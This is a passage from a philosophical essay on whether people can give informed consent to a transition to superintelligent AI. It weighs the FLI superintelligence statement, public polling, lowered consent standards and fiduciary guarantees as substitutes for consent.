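In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) makes a more moderate case. He thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, and compares the attempt to a fern controlling General Motors. He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI and to make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which would lack at least one of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Rost's bibliography lists the essay under the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft", but its real subtitle is about closing the gates to smarter-than-human AI and building something else instead.

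Aguirre complains that the debate has sidelined nearly all of humanity, which he calls "deeply wrong", and he wants the decision to build more powerful and independent systems to be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole". He does not claim that consent is impossible, and he would leave open the option of going further if people chose it after a meaningful global dialogue and with strong safety guarantees. His position therefore avoids the main problem with Yampolskiy's, but he gives no standard for how much people would have to understand before deciding.

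The *Statement on Superintelligence* turns a similar view into a public demand. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched it in October 2025. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Rost (2026) counts more than 133,000 signatures. Fortune (2025) reported the signatories' complaint that companies are pursuing superintelligence without broad public consent.

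Buy-in is a weaker condition than informed consent because people can strongly support a plan without understanding it. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems could produce such support. A scientific consensus on safety would help, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted the result. A government could meet both of the Statement's conditions and still lack valid consent to the transition.

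Even the present evidence of public opinion is limited. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Aguirre as saying that AI developers have not asked humanity whether what they are doing is acceptable, and that his institute did. The institute polled only Americans, and found that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. This is good evidence that Americans do not support an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that humanity has given an informed refusal. If people need to understand the transition to give informed consent, they also need to understand it to give an informed refusal, and they can't do that by answering a two-minute poll.

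The best objection to a prohibition is the harm to people who would have benefited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades. The paper acknowledges downsides but argues that racing to build superintelligence would be more dangerous, and it asks how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. At that level of risk, a long delay seems easy to justify. It would be harder to justify if better evidence lowered the estimated risk to one in a million while people continued to die of diseases that superintelligence could cure. Supporters of a ban would then have to say whether people's failure to understand superintelligence was enough by itself to keep it illegal.

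These campaigners also focus mostly on whether to build superintelligence, while the transition proposal is about dividing resources after someone has built it. By then, the prohibition has either ended or failed. Extending their arguments to the later decision is reasonable, but public support for building a superintelligent adviser would not be consent to everything it recommended.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of promising a more democratic future while refusing to let people decide whether to build superintelligence. The essay too hastily infers what the public would choose from surveys showing a general dislike of AI, but its complaint about timing is sound. The best time to decide that nobody may use an AI's recommendation as a reason to skip consent is before a superintelligence exists, while human experts can still check each other's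 advice and people can still turn back.

### Accepting a lower standard of understanding

Another response is to accept that voters will never understand everything and count their permission as valid anyway. Several philosophers hold that consent requires much less comprehension than doctors usually assume. They include Bromwich and Millum, as well as Miller and Wertheimer, who defend the fair-transaction account. None of them proposes a standard for the transition, but one consistent with their views might require voters to understand that the change is permanent, that digital minds would become far more powerful than humans, and that nobody can check all the adviser's reasons. It might also require the adviser to disclose everything it could explain.

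Most adults could meet this standard, and examiners could test whether they had. It would also respect the choice of a voter who knew how little she understood and decided to take the risk, as people do when they join the army, emigrate or marry.

Lowering the standard for consent because a plan is hard to understand gives people an incentive to propose incomprehensible plans. Suppose one adviser offers a modest plan that voters can follow, and another offers a grander plan that nobody can. If voters had to understand each plan only as well as humans can, the second adviser would have less to explain. A doctor would have a similar incentive if choosing a more obscure operation made it easier to get consent.

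A fixed standard would remove this incentive. Before any adviser made a proposal, people could list the facts that voters must understand about an irreversible plan, and rule out any plan for which voters could not understand them. The list might include who could overrule human courts, what humans could lose, and how they could recover it. A plan might still pass if voters could not understand its purpose, as long as they could understand its consequences for human control.

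Even then, a voter would have given permission without good reason to think the plan suited her. This matters less in a marriage, because both spouses have agreed to it and either can leave. In an AI transition, her poorly informed "yes" would help bind a neighbour who understood just as little and voted "no".

### Guarantees in place of consent

People often benefit from arrangements they don't understand when someone guarantees the result. An American who puts $20,000 in a bank has probably never read its accounts. She doesn't need to, because a federal insurer will repay up to $250,000 if the bank fails. A government could try to protect people from the transition in the same way, by guaranteeing every human an income, medical care, somewhere to live under human government, and freedom from any attempt to change their values without their agreement.

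The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent provides one basis for this approach in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011). As Rost explains, Fox-Decent sees the state as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another's interests, such as a trustee managing a child's money. The child need not have chosen the trustee or understand the investments. Rost considers this the theory most compatible with government by AI, though he does not think it solves the problem. The arrangement must remain revocable, and the people it serves must be able to judge how well it works. A court can remove a trustee who loses the child's money, but humans might be unable to remove digital minds, or to notice that anything had gone wrong.

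A bank's customer can rely on the insurer because it will still exist if the bank fails. After the transition, there may be no human institution strong enough to enforce a promise against digital minds. Guarantees would also have to last a very long time. A guarantee with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90% chance, its yearly risk of failure would have to be about 1 in 9,500. No human constitution has lasted long enough to show that anyone can achieve this.

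Engineers might try to build digital minds that want to keep the promise, so that no outside enforcer is needed. If this worked, it could be the most durable guarantee. But voters would have to trust the adviser's claim that it had worked, and their consent was doubtful partly because they cannot check such claims.

Guarantees also protect only the interests someone thought to include. An income and a house would satisfy a person who wants a comfortable old age, but would do little for one who thinks humans should go on governing the world. Promising the second person a human-run town wouldn't address the objection, just as promising clean blood wouldn't address the objection of a patient who refuses a transfusion on religious grounds.

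The most ambitious reply is that a strong enough guarantee would make consent unnecessary. People must consent to an operation because it would otherwise violate their rights. If the transition took nothing from anyone, endangered no one and left everybody free to live as before, perhaps they would have no right to waive. Some small steps fit this description, such as running a few digital minds on spare computers, but it is hard to see how a plan that permanently made humans a tiny minority among far more powerful beings could fit it. Guarantees can still reduce how much people need to understand. For example, a voter who knows she will keep her home needn't follow every forecast about property, but she would need some reason other than the adviser's word to believe that the guarantee would hold.
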